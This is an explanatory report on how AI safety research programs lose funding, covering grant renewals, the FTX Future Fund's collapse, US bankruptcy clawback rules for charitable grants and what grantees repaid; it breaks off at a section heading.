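# Protecting long-horizon AI safety research when a major funder fails or withdraws

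## How a research program can lose its funding

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The companies that build the systems do part of it, and universities and small nonprofits, which have little to sell and depend mainly on grants, do much of the rest. A funder is a person, foundation, company or government body that pays for such work without buying its results, and a grantee is the organisation or person that receives the money.

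Some of the problems could take five or ten years to solve, but grants usually run for one to three. Two typical examples come from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2021 it recommended $1.5 million over three years for Percy Liang's work on AI safety at Stanford University, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, an entry in an independent copy of the funder's grant database. In 2022 it recommended $1.25 million over two years for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. Both recipients had received earlier grants, Liang in 2017 and the Center eight months before its November 2022 grant.

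A long program depends on a series of renewals, so its chance of lasting a decade can be poor even when each renewal is likely. A ten-year program on two-year grants needs four renewals after the first grant. If each renewal has a 90% chance of coming through, and the chances are independent, the program has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of reaching its tenth year. With three-year grants it needs three renewals and the chance is 73%, while with one-year grants it needs nine and the chance is 39%. The 90% figure is invented, and real renewals aren't independent, since a funder who was happy last time is more likely to be happy again.

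### What the money pays for, and how long it lasts

Most of the money goes to salaries. The Alignment Research Center's grant is about $52,000 a month, which at American rates pays for perhaps three or four researchers. A group like that can't cut its spending much without cutting staff. Groups that run experiments also need computing power, either on their own chips or on rented ones.

The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. The Center's grant was for general support, so it was unrestricted and could be spent on anything that served the Center's mission, including rent, lawyers and accounting staff. Liang's grant was restricted to research that he led on AI safety and alignment. This difference is mostly a bookkeeping matter in normal times, but in a crisis it determines whether a grantee can use the money it has to cover a shortfall elsewhere, because moving restricted money to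 another purpose generally requires the funder's consent.

Runway is the number of months a program can continue on the money it holds. Dividing cash by monthly spending tends to overstate it. Suppose a nonprofit spends $150,000 a month and has $1.8 million in the bank, an apparent runway of twelve months. If a funder restricted $600,000 of that to a fellowship scheme that hasn't started yet, the runway for everything else is eight months. If closing down would also cost $300,000 in notice pay and the rest of a lease, the directors have to start closing after six months unless new money has arrived by then.

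### Why a sudden stop hurts long programs most

A six-month study that loses its funding in month four can often still produce a paper. A ten-year program that stops in year four loses more than its remaining six years, because much of what it has produced exists only in people's heads: which approaches failed and why, how the code works, and what the next experiment was going to be. Those people can't wait for a new funder, because they need an income and AI companies are hiring. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit with an unusually large grant, advertises pay well above nonprofit and academic norms but concedes that it won't match the equity offered by the leading companies. Once most of a team has taken other jobs, a funder who offers the same sum six months later is mostly paying to restart the work.

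Doctoral students are in an even worse position, since an unfinished doctorate is worth very little. Some expenses also continue after the income stops. Leases and contracts for reserved computing time run for a fixed term, and ending one early usually incurs a penalty, which makes the program's remaining money run out sooner.

Some of the damage comes before funding stops. A group with eight months of runway can't honestly offer anyone a five-year job, so it hires people who can tolerate the risk and picks questions it can answer before the money runs out.

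### Who the funders are

As of late 2026, the largest established funder of independent AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched in 2011. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, on global health and animal welfare as well as AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It is on track to give $2 billion this year. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025, according to its chief executive, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. These totalled $34.92 million in 2025, and the fund expects a total between $20 million and $40 million for 2026, according to its *Further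 Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from several governments, charities and companies (£5.6 million of it from OpenAI) and has chosen its first 60 grantees, as announced in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AI companies and the people who work for them are another source of money. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, its co-founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, and roughly half its employees take part in a donation-matching scheme. It went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as reported in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO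 Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, which would make the 5% worth about $75 billion.

It is unclear how much of the new company money will reach independent safety researchers. Anthropic told Olson that much of its own safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving.

The older funders differ greatly in size. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to one nonprofit, Redwood Research, which is slightly more than Tallinn's entire 2025 round and about as much as the Alignment Project. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure of Redwood's kind "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, though Resolution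 hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results to show. If Coefficient withdrew, Tallinn's fund and the Alignment Project together could not replace even the base grant, and they have their own grantees to support.

### The FTX Future Fund

The field has already lost a big funder once. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In its launch announcement, the fund named FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as the foundation's main donor, with major contributions from Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. A small team under Nick Beckstead chose the grants. They wanted to move fast and planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

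By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) took both numbers from archived copies of the fund's website, which had since gone offline. Of the 262 grants and investments, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. Nearly half of the grants were for less than $50,000. By 1 September the total had reached $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).

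FTX collapsed in November 2022. US prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. (Howcroft dates both events to the 11th.) Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants, and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

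Bloomberg, citing one anonymous person familiar with the fund, reported that about $90 million in promised money had not been paid. That would be more than half of the $160 million the fund had awarded by September. The actual share may be slightly lower, because the fund had another ten weeks to make awards.

Korbinian Kettnaker, whose story Howcroft tells, was one of the people waiting for money. He had won a Future Fund grant of $158,000 for a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, which he started in October 2022 and expected to take four years. Tuition was about £27,000 a year and his stipend £18,000, so the grant would have paid for roughly three of the four years. The money hadn't come by November, but he expected it in time for his first end-of-term bill. When he read about FTX in the news, he didn't at first realize that it affected him. His college gave him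 until 31 January to find another funder. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on 1 February, less than twelve weeks after the bankruptcy filing.

Most grantees probably could not have detected the fraud at FTX. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, did turn down $7.5 million after checking the funder, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000 for work on bioweapon security, but neither would tell Bloomberg why. Ridge Barker, a partner at the law firm Withers, told Bloomberg that large investors such as Sequoia Capital and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan had done far more checking than any nonprofit could afford, and had still invested in FTX. A doctoral student is not going to find a fraud that those investors missed, so protection has to come mainly from arrangements that still work when the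 grantee has misjudged the funder.

### Four kinds of loss

Money can fail a grantee in four ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

A grantee may have to return some of a grant it has already received, even if it has spent the money. This risk arises mostly when a funder becomes insolvent, meaning it cannot pay its debts. In bankruptcy, the funder's assets and legal claims form an estate that is managed for the benefit of its creditors. The estate's managers can sometimes recover money the funder paid out earlier, which is called clawback. The harm starts well before anyone files a claim, because money that a grantee is afraid to spend does not extend its runway. 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, received $350,000 from the Future Fund in August 2022. After FTX collapsed, the nonprofit's spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had not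 spent the money and had no immediate plans to. It had already spent an earlier $25,000, which was wired by North Dimension, one of the more than 130 entities in the FTX bankruptcy.

A research program can lose its funding when a funder promises money and then doesn't pay it. This happened to Kettnaker and to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. ProPublica was expecting instalments in April 2023 and April 2024 from Building a Stronger Future, a Bankman-Fried family foundation, but learned that both were on hold. Fortune reported that ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to keep the work going. Kettnaker had no other resources, so losing the grant ended his project.

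Funder withdrawal means that a solvent funder stops giving, for whatever reason, sometimes after promising the money. In 2021, cuts to Britain's foreign aid budget left the government's research agency, UK Research and Innovation, £120 million short. According to Times Higher Education, the agency announced that it would stop paying for most projects in schemes such as the Global Challenges Research Fund and the Newton Fund later that year, and that the remaining awards might shrink. Although the agency was in no danger of insolvency, its grantees lost funding they had built projects around, and more than 650 academics signed an open letter against the decision.

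*Missed renewals.* A grant ends on the agreed date and the expected renewal doesn't follow. Nobody has broken a promise, so the grantee has no claim on anyone. The funder may have new priorities, new staff or less money. UK Research and Innovation also stopped approving new awards under the schemes it was cutting, so anyone whose project was about to end couldn't get another award from them. This is probably the most common of the four losses, but it's hard to count because a program that winds down at the end of its grant rarely makes the news. The grantee does at least know the end date from the start and can plan for it.

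*Simultaneous cuts.* When one funder fails, asking others to replace it works only if they still have money. Funders are correlated when their ability to give rises and falls together, usually because they hold the same assets. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that this would leave Moskovitz, Tallinn and the companies' own staff poorer. One commenter on Chen's draft relayed a 10% estimate from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether safety funding would matter less if AI had stalled. It might, but a team in the fourth year of a ten-year program would still have salaries to pay, and other grantees would be asking the same funders for help.

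## How a bankruptcy estate reclaims past grants

When a funder becomes insolvent, its creditors share whatever it has left. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has $40 million, so each creditor can expect about 40 cents on the dollar. If the company gave a charity $2 million shortly before it failed, the creditors have $2 million less to share, and in many cases American law lets them recover it. A Senate report in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, the main federal statute on the subject, traces this rule to an English act of 1570.

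A trustee runs the bankruptcy estate and brings its lawsuits. In a reorganisation such as FTX's, the bankrupt company usually does this itself, under new managers and with much the same powers. To claw back a grant, the trustee has to show that the law allows the estate to cancel the payment, and then recover the money from someone who received it. Two kinds of cancellable payment matter to grantees. A preference is a payment that favoured one existing creditor over the others shortly before the bankruptcy. A fraudulent transfer is a payment made to cheat creditors, or made for too little in return while the payer was insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. Fraudulent transfers are the bigger danger because most grants are gifts, but preferences caused much of the early alarm after FTX collapsed.

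### Preferences

A company close to failure might pay one supplier in full and leave the others with almost nothing. Under section 547, an estate can undo such a payment if it meets five conditions, which the U.S. Supreme Court has summarised. The payment must benefit a creditor, pay a debt that already existed, be made while the payer was insolvent, be made within 90 days before the bankruptcy (or a year if the creditor is an insider, such as one of the payer's directors), and give the creditor more than its share of the estate would have been. Insolvency is easy for the trustee to show because, under the U.S. Code, courts presume it for the 90 days before the bankruptcy.

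An ordinary gift fails this test because it doesn't pay a debt. The statute doesn't define "antecedent debt," but Bernstein's *Preference Actions, Part 4* gives its common-sense meaning as a debt the payer incurred before making the payment. A funder who simply sends a grant owed the grantee nothing beforehand.

If a funder pledges money in a three-year agreement signed in March and pays an instalment in September, the instalment may have paid an existing debt, provided that the March agreement was legally binding, which depends on state law and the agreement's wording. Judge Wiles, of the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan, heard a commercial case about a similar problem. In the 90 days before going bankrupt, a Navy contractor had paid a supplier under a contract that was months older. The supplier called the payments prepayments, and the trustee called them payments on an existing debt.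 The same question arises with a grant instalment, because the grantee usually hasn't done the work when the money arrives.

A grantee who received payment on a binding pledge still has a defence if both the debt and the payment were in the ordinary course of the two parties' affairs. Payments would fit that description fairly well if the funder had paid every instalment on the agreed date for two years, but not if it suddenly paid three at once in its last week.

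In the days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, lawyers gave its grantees conflicting advice. Some warned that the estate would probably ask for anything paid since about mid-August. Others thought a preference claim against a Future Fund grantee was very unlikely to succeed. They were partly answering different questions, since a demand letter costs an estate almost nothing and it may send one even when its case is weak. Whether a preference claim would succeed also depended on whether the grant agreement had created a debt before the money arrived, and few of the lawyers had seen the agreements. Even a grantee that escaped a preference claim would not have been safe, because fraudulent-transfer claims cover a longer period. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so all its grants fell within that period.

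### Payments made with intent to defraud

Under section 548, a trustee can cancel a payment if the payer made it with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors. Only the payer's intent counts, so a grantee can't defeat the claim by showing that it didn't know of that intent.

Intent is usually hard to prove, but courts can presume intent to defraud when a payment came from a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. C.F. Foods, a Pennsylvania candy wholesaler, attracted more than $25 million from investors, and about 97% of its reported sales never happened. Between December 1995 and January 1999, it made 24 payments totaling $72,200 to the religious charity Campus Crusade for Christ. The trustee sued for the whole sum and won in 2002.

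In *Liebersohn v. Campus Crusade for Christ, Inc.*, Judge Carey reasoned that anyone running a Ponzi scheme must know that the last investors will lose their money, and that knowing this amounts to intending it. He applied this inference to C.F. Foods' gifts to Campus Crusade because giving money to charities brought the collapse closer, though nobody suggested that the company had tried to cheat Campus Crusade. The gifts were part of $1.7 million that C.F. Foods gave to charities in its last four years. The trustee's accountant said they had helped the company look profitable and generous to investors.

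This inference, which lawyers call the Ponzi presumption, has limits. In 2013, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota adopted it for lawsuits brought by the bankruptcy estate of Tom Petters, who ran a $3.65 billion fraud in the state. Two years later, Minnesota's supreme court rejected it for claims under state law because, according to the law firm Lommen, the judges found no such presumption in the statute's wording. The trustee also has to prove that there was a Ponzi scheme. In 2012, a federal appeals court let a charity keep its donations because the other side had asserted a Ponzi scheme without hard facts to support it (Bankruptcy Strategist, 2012).

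The presumption did not clearly fit FTX, because taking customers' deposits is fraud but doesn't depend on paying old investors with new investors' money. Bankman-Fried's conviction would still have helped the estate show intent, and the estate could also bring another type of claim that required no proof of intent.

### Gifts made while insolvent

A trustee can also cancel a payment as constructively fraudulent if the payer received less than reasonably equivalent value for it and was in poor financial condition at the time. The payer meets the second condition if it was insolvent or became so by making the payment, had unreasonably little capital left for its business, or was taking on debts that it expected to be unable to pay. Carey held that the trustee must show that each element is more likely than not.

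Reasonably equivalent value means that the payer got back something worth about as much, in financial terms, as it paid. The leading case on charities, from 1995, involved Michael Douglas, a convicted fraudster who ran a Ponzi scheme through three corporations. Some of the money went to five religious organisations, which spent it on missionary work, earthquake relief in San Francisco, and a chicken hatchery and a children's dormitory in Africa. A court-appointed receiver, whose job resembled a bankruptcy trustee's, won a $509,000 judgment against the organisations. They appealed and largely lost.

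In *Scholes v. Lehmann*, the judge, Posner (1995), looked at whether the payment had left the payer's creditors worse off. By that test, he wrote, a gift to a charity is never a full exchange, since "Otherwise it would not be a gift". If a company spends $500,000 on computers, its creditors can sell them, but they have nothing to sell if the money went to a children's dormitory or AI alignment research, however much good it did.

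The other side can argue that a corporate donor gets a better reputation in return for its money. It may, but that reputation is of little use to creditors once the company is bankrupt, and in the C.F. Foods case the same point became evidence of fraud. A second argument is that the funder wanted the research done and got it. But every gift gets the donor something they wanted, so accepting this argument would abolish the rule.

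Posner applied Illinois law outside bankruptcy, but he noted that the state's newer statute used almost the same words as the federal one. Judges still rely on the case. Go Syfert's citation page for *Scholes v. Lehmann* lists a 2023 bankruptcy decision that quotes it in a trustee's suit against a Methodist church in Alabama.

When a funder fails honestly, the date it became insolvent matters a great deal. A gift that a healthy company made eighteen months before an unexpected crash isn't constructively fraudulent, because the company could afford it. A fraud, however, can be insolvent from the start. Posner held that Douglas's corporations were, because every investor they cheated had a claim against them, including investors who hadn't found out yet.

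### How far back an estate can go

The look-back period is how far before the bankruptcy a trustee can reach to recover a payment. Under section 548 it is two years (one year before Congress changed it in 2005). But section 544 also lets a trustee use any claim that one of the funder's ordinary creditors could have brought under state law, and state periods are longer, typically four or five years according to Nonprofit Quarterly. In Pennsylvania, where C.F. Foods was based, the period was four years. For actual fraud, it was four years or one year from when a creditor could reasonably have discovered the transfer, whichever was later. If the federal tax authority is a creditor, some courts have also let trustees use its collection period, which can be ten years.

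The trustee has a separate deadline for suing, which under section 546 of the Bankruptcy Code is normally two years after the court's order opening the case. In a voluntary bankruptcy, that order takes effect on the day of filing. If the court appoints a first trustee within those two years, that trustee has at least a year from the appointment to sue. This time is added to the state look-back period. C.F. Foods made its first gift to Campus Crusade in December 1995, and the trustee sued four and a half years later, in June 2000. Carey held that the suit was in time because the gift was less than four years old when the bankruptcy case opened, and federal law then gave the trustee two more years. With a four-year state period, a grantee may have to wait almost six years after a payment to be sure that nobody will sue.

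The FTX estate's ordinary deadline to sue grantees was November 2024. Neither a demand letter nor negotiations extend such a deadline. The estate can ask the court for more time, or ask a grantee to sign a tolling agreement, which extends the deadline by consent. A grantee might reasonably sign one to avoid an immediate lawsuit while it negotiates, but it gives up the chance that the original deadline will pass before the estate sues. A grantee that had signed nothing and that the estate hadn't sued by the deadline was generally safe from these claims.

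### Good faith and the charitable safe harbour

Section 548 protects a recipient who acted in good faith, but only to the extent that the recipient gave the payer value. A nonprofit that sold a company $80,000 of security testing for $100,000 could keep $80,000. Campus Crusade admitted that it had given C.F. Foods no value in return, so its good faith didn't protect it. Most grantees would be in the same position.

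Congress created an exception for charity in the *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998*. According to the Tenth Circuit (2013), a federal appeals court, the act exempts a gift to a qualified charity from a claim of constructive fraud if the gift doesn't exceed 15% of the donor's gross income for the year. A larger gift also qualifies if it was consistent with the donor's past giving. Someone with an income of $10 million could therefore give $1.5 million while insolvent, and the charity could keep it.

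It is unclear what happens if the same person gives $1 million to each of three charities. Reicher points out in *Drafting Glitches* that the wording could require each gift to stay under 15%, in which case all three are safe, or the total to stay under 15%, in which case 30% is too much.

The safe harbour does little for AI safety research, for several reasons:

- The donor must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Carey refused to apply it to C.F. Foods for this reason, and it doesn't cover gifts from a bankrupt company or foundation.
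- The recipient must be a government body or an organisation that meets the American tax code's definition of a charity. This leaves out individual researchers and, in general, charities set up abroad.
- The gift must be cash or a financial instrument such as shares, so a gift of computers wouldn't count.
- It covers only constructive fraud. If the donor meant to cheat creditors, ABI, an association of bankruptcy professionals, notes that the safe harbour doesn't apply.

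Where the protection applies, it is fairly complete. Section 544 (reproduced on FindLaw) extends it to state-law claims, so a trustee can't avoid it by using a state statute with a four-year lookback.

Some states have gone further. After the Petters trustee sued more than 200 recipients, including some charities, Minnesota passed a law in 2012 that cut the period for reclaiming charitable gifts from six years to two by removing older gifts from the definition of a transfer (Phelps, *Legislative Protection for Charities Caught by Ponzi Clawbacks*, 2012). The rule is still in force and covers gifts from companies as well as people (Minnesota Legislature, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). The two years run back from the lawsuit, which protects more gifts than counting back from the bankruptcy would. But a state can't shorten the federal period, so a Minnesota charity remains exposed for gifts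 made in the two years before the bankruptcy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, a nonprofit that the FTX estate sued, thinks it would be a substantial improvement if Congress extended the federal safe harbour to companies. Another participant in the same online discussion was doubtful. He argued that a 15% rule would be hard to adapt, since a grocery chain has enormous income but tiny profits, and that a generous rule would encourage a failing company to give its money away before creditors could get it. He also argued that a charity at least got some use from the money, while the victims got none. The concern about failing companies giving money away seems strong for companies like FTX, which paid Lightcone over about seven months in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy that November. Even a generous safe harbour would not have protected Lightcone if the estate could prove intent to defraud.

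### Money that passed through other hands

Grants often pass through several accounts before reaching the grantee. Under section 550, a trustee can recover from the first recipient, from anyone for whose benefit the payer made the transfer, and from later recipients. Later recipients have a better defence than the first, because they can keep the money if they took it for value, in good faith and without knowing that the estate could cancel the original transfer.

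Suppose a company gives $5 million to its own foundation, the foundation grants $500,000 to a research group, and then only the company goes bankrupt. The foundation is the first recipient and the group is a later one. The trustee can sue the group even though the foundation is solvent, but can't collect the same money from both. The group's defence depends on having given "value" for the grant. The statute refers to value given to the bankrupt for first recipients but only to value for later ones, so the group could argue that its promise to carry out the foundation's research project was enough. This is a better argument than a direct grantee has, but a research grant is still much closer to a gift than to a sale.

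The group's employees and landlord are in a much stronger position, because they provided work and office space in exchange for the money they received. The estate's claim also depends on where the foundation's money came from. If a company paid an employee an ordinary salary and she donated part of it, the company got her work in return, so its estate normally has no claim on the salary or the donation.

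Sometimes the intermediary doesn't count as a recipient. In *Bonded Financial Services v. European American Bank* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a first recipient must have dominion over the money, meaning the right to use it for its own purposes. A bank that credits a cheque to a customer's account is only a conduit. The same test can determine whether a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money for someone else's project, has to repay a grant. If the sponsor was only a conduit, the trustee can't recover from it, but the project then becomes the first recipient and loses the better defence available to later recipients.

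### Grantees who have already spent the money

The religious organisations in *Scholes* argued that they couldn't return money they no longer had. Posner rejected this argument because accepting it would give anyone who received a doubtful payment a reason to spend it immediately. A court can order a grantee to pay back the value of its grant out of its other funds.

In practice, a trustee may settle for less when a grantee has no money, since there is little to gain from winning a judgment that nobody can pay. Habryka said that Lightcone had spent or contractually committed its FTX money by the time the fraud became clear, and that it was out of money by early 2023. He asked Lightcone's two biggest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities.

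Creditors can't normally force a charity into bankruptcy. Section 303 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code excludes any corporation that isn't "a moneyed, business, or commercial corporation". In *In the Matter of Allen University*, a federal appeals court relied on similar words in an older statute to stop creditors from forcing a nonprofit university in South Carolina into reorganisation. A charity can do some business without losing this protection. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas (2005) dismissed a petition by a housing charity's flooring and carpet-cleaning contractors, although the charity ran its apartments much like any other landlord.

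A charity can still file for bankruptcy voluntarily, and an estate that wins a judgment can try to collect from the charity's bank account in the usual way. The protection doesn't cover individuals, including researchers who received grants personally.

### Whether repayment creates a claim

A charity that repays a grant might hope to recover some of the money as a creditor. This can be worth a lot if the estate turns out to have substantial assets, as FTX's did. FTX's reorganisation plan projected that general creditors would be repaid in full.

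The case for such a claim starts with section 502(h) of the Bankruptcy Code, under which a court treats a claim "arising from the recovery of property" as if it had existed before the bankruptcy. That wording seems to imply that people who return money will have claims, and in the case of a preference they generally do. The Ninth Circuit (2008) held that when a creditor had to return $34,000 that a debtor had paid him on an existing debt, the return revived his old claim. A charity could add that the funder chose to pay for its research and that the charity did the research.

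The argument against this is that a creditor in that position was owed money before the payment, while the recipient of a gift was not. In the Ninth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel's *In re Walldesign, Inc* (2018), a company had paid $5,928.66 for oak wine barrels that went to its owner's vineyard. The seller repaid the company's estate, filed a claim for the same amount, and lost. The company had never received any barrels, so there was no debt to revive. The panel quoted an earlier decision that if the recipient gave nothing for a fraudulent transfer, "there is nothing to reinstate". An Eighth Circuit decision also reads section 502(h) as a rule about how to treat existing claims, not as a source of new ones.

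The second view is better supported. *Walldesign* isn't a binding precedent, but it cites several other courts, and the barrel seller had a more sympathetic case than most charities because it had at least delivered goods to somebody. A charity that repays a pure gift should assume it won't get any of the money back, but one that repays an instalment of a binding pledge has a much better argument, because the repayment leaves that part of the pledge unpaid again. The charity has to repay before it can claim, since section 502(d) requires a court to reject claims from anyone who still owes the estate a recoverable payment.

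### Grantees outside the United States

A clawback is harder to collect from a grantee abroad, but still possible. A US trustee may get a judgment at home, but generally needs a local court's help to enforce it if all the grantee's money is outside the US. The trustee may instead be able to sue under the law of the grantee's country, which has different defences and deadlines, so the grantee can't assume that the American deadline for suing protects it. English law, for example, has one rule for gifts that an insolvent company made in the previous two years, and another, with no fixed look-back period, for transfers meant to put assets beyond creditors' reach. The cost of foreign lawyers will often deter a trustee from pursuing a $30,000 stipend, but not a grant of several million dollars.

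### A worked example

Suppose a company gives an American research charity $2 million in four payments of $500,000. The first comes 5 years before the company goes bankrupt, the second 3 years before, the third 10 months before and the last 30 days before. The charity acted in good faith, and the state's look-back period is four years. The table shows which claims the estate could bring in time, whether or not it would win them.

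| Time before bankruptcy | Preference | Federal fraudulent transfer | State fraudulent transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Only if it paid a binding pledge | Yes | Yes |
| 10 months | No, unless the charity is an insider | Yes | Yes |
| 3 years | No | No | Yes |
| 5 years | No | No | Only if a longer period applies |

If the company was honest and became insolvent eight months before filing, the charity probably risks only the latest $500,000, because the company could afford the earlier gifts. If the company was a Ponzi scheme throughout, the last three payments, totaling $1.5 million, are at risk. The oldest payment could be at risk too if state law gives creditors extra time to discover a hidden fraud.

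Minnesota's rule would reduce the $1.5 million to $1 million. The payment made three years before the bankruptcy would be more than two years old when the trustee sues, so state law would no longer cover it. The federal claim on the two latest payments would remain.

A binding pledge could help the charity because, under the statute, satisfying an existing debt counts as value. If the company had bound itself to all four payments more than five years before the bankruptcy, the charity could argue that each one discharged a debt and so wasn't a gift. The estate would reply that the original promise was a gift, and that paying it in instalments doesn't change that. If the charity won, it would have a defence for the two middle payments, but the estate could still try to reclaim the latest one as a preference. If the charity had to return that payment, it would have a $500,000 claim against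 the estate. A pledge made within the look-back period helps much less, since a trustee can cancel a promise as well as a payment.

### Precautions and their cost

The easiest precaution is for a grantee to record, for every payment, the legal entity that sent it, the date, and the agreement it was paid under. This takes perhaps an hour per grant. A payer's name may mean little at the time, as with North Dimension and 1Day Sooner, but the grantee can later use the record to work out whether the payer is bankrupt, which look-back periods apply, and whether the grantee was a first or a later recipient. If the grantee gave the funder anything with a market price, such as software or consulting, it should also keep the invoices.

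Checking donors is of limited use. Posner thought it hardly feasible for charities to screen them, and professional investors missed the fraud at FTX. Spending a few hours reading a company's audited accounts, or noticing that it has none, might still catch an obvious problem. It also helps to show good faith, though that isn't a defence for a first recipient that gave no value in return. Asking which entity will pay is more useful. Money from a foundation that a donor endowed ten years ago is safer than money from the donor's company, because the donor gave it away long before most look-back periods begin.

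Setting money aside is, in Posner's words, "feasible but costly". If, in the worked example, there is a 2% chance that the company is a Ponzi scheme and the estate would settle for half of what it could claim, the expected loss is 2% of $750,000, or $15,000. (The 2% and the settlement rate are invented.) Holding back all $1.5 million would leave three-quarters of the charity's research money unspent to cover a loss that will probably never happen. But a bill for $750,000 could close the charity, so the expected loss understates the danger. A general reserve that can also cover a late grant or a missed renewal makes more sense than a fund for clawbacks alone. Posner also mentioned insurance, but could find only limited policies, perhaps just for real estate.

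Once a funder is visibly failing, a grantee should stop spending that funder's money if it can, move what is left to a separate account, and keep all its correspondence with the funder. Stopping interrupts the project, which may be too great a sacrifice for a group with no other income.

Early advice from a bankruptcy lawyer is worth paying for. A first consultation might cost a few thousand dollars, while the estate's claim could be for hundreds of thousands. Habryka took several months to choose a lawyer after the FTX estate began contacting Lightcone. Practically every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait before replying, because it wasn't clear that the estate was ready to settle and it could use anything he said against him. The estate later sued, and its complaint mentioned the unanswered messages. Habryka now thinks not responding was "kind of a mistake".

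## What grantees repaid after FTX and earlier frauds

Most of the FTX grantees whose settlements are public gave the estate all or nearly all of what it asked for, and several had already spent the money. The estate's lawyers wrote to charities during 2023 and 2024, and the charities took advice and usually paid. Few fought in court. The public cases aren't a fair sample, because the estate had to file only its larger settlements on the open docket, and a charity that repaid everything has more reason to announce it than one that ignored a letter and never heard back.

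### The largest settlement

The largest sum came from Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in the United States and Britain. They were the legal home of 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Together they paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid $22.54 million and the British one $4,246,503. They announced the settlements in December 2023, about thirteen months after FTX filed for bankruptcy.

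The American charity had also received about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, and the estate let it keep that. A commenter on a post by Habryka about the settlement thought that the charity probably had no workable defence for the 2022 money but a fairly strong one for the older money. Most of the older money arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy, and it's much less clear that Alameda was insolvent then. Suing over it might have cost the estate more than it could expect to win. The estate gave up that claim and recovered 89% of everything the charity had received from FTX, without a trial.

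Effective Ventures told donors that none of their new gifts would go to the FTX estate. The settlement money came either from FTX itself or from donors who knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. The assurance mattered because the news broke while the charities' projects were raising money for the next year, and few people will give to a charity if they expect the money to go to a bankrupt company's creditors.

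The charities had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate their dealings with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a search of tens of thousands of documents and messages, the firm reported nothing to suggest that the charities' staff, project leaders or trustees had known of the fraud. This didn't reduce what the charities owed, because not knowing about a fraud is not by itself a defence for someone who received a gift.

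### Grantees that still had the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022 and still had most of it when FTX collapsed. ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It stopped spending the grant, waited for the bankruptcy to become clearer, and returned the money in 2024 after deducting its legal and administrative expenses.

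ARC called setting aside the $1.25 million an easy decision because other supporters were happy to replace the money. In the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy recommended a two-year grant to ARC for the same amount, though it may not have intended the grant as a replacement. Without such support, ARC would have had to give up about two years of work at the new grant's rate of funding.

Two other recipients agreed to give everything back. BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university research groups with hiring and purchases, returned its FTX money through a settlement. Stanford University promised in September 2023 to return its gifts "in their entirety" (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). Most of that money was for research on preventing pandemics. The promise came just after the estate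 sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school. With an endowment in the tens of billions of dollars, Stanford could easily afford to return the alleged $5.5 million.

### Grantees that had spent it

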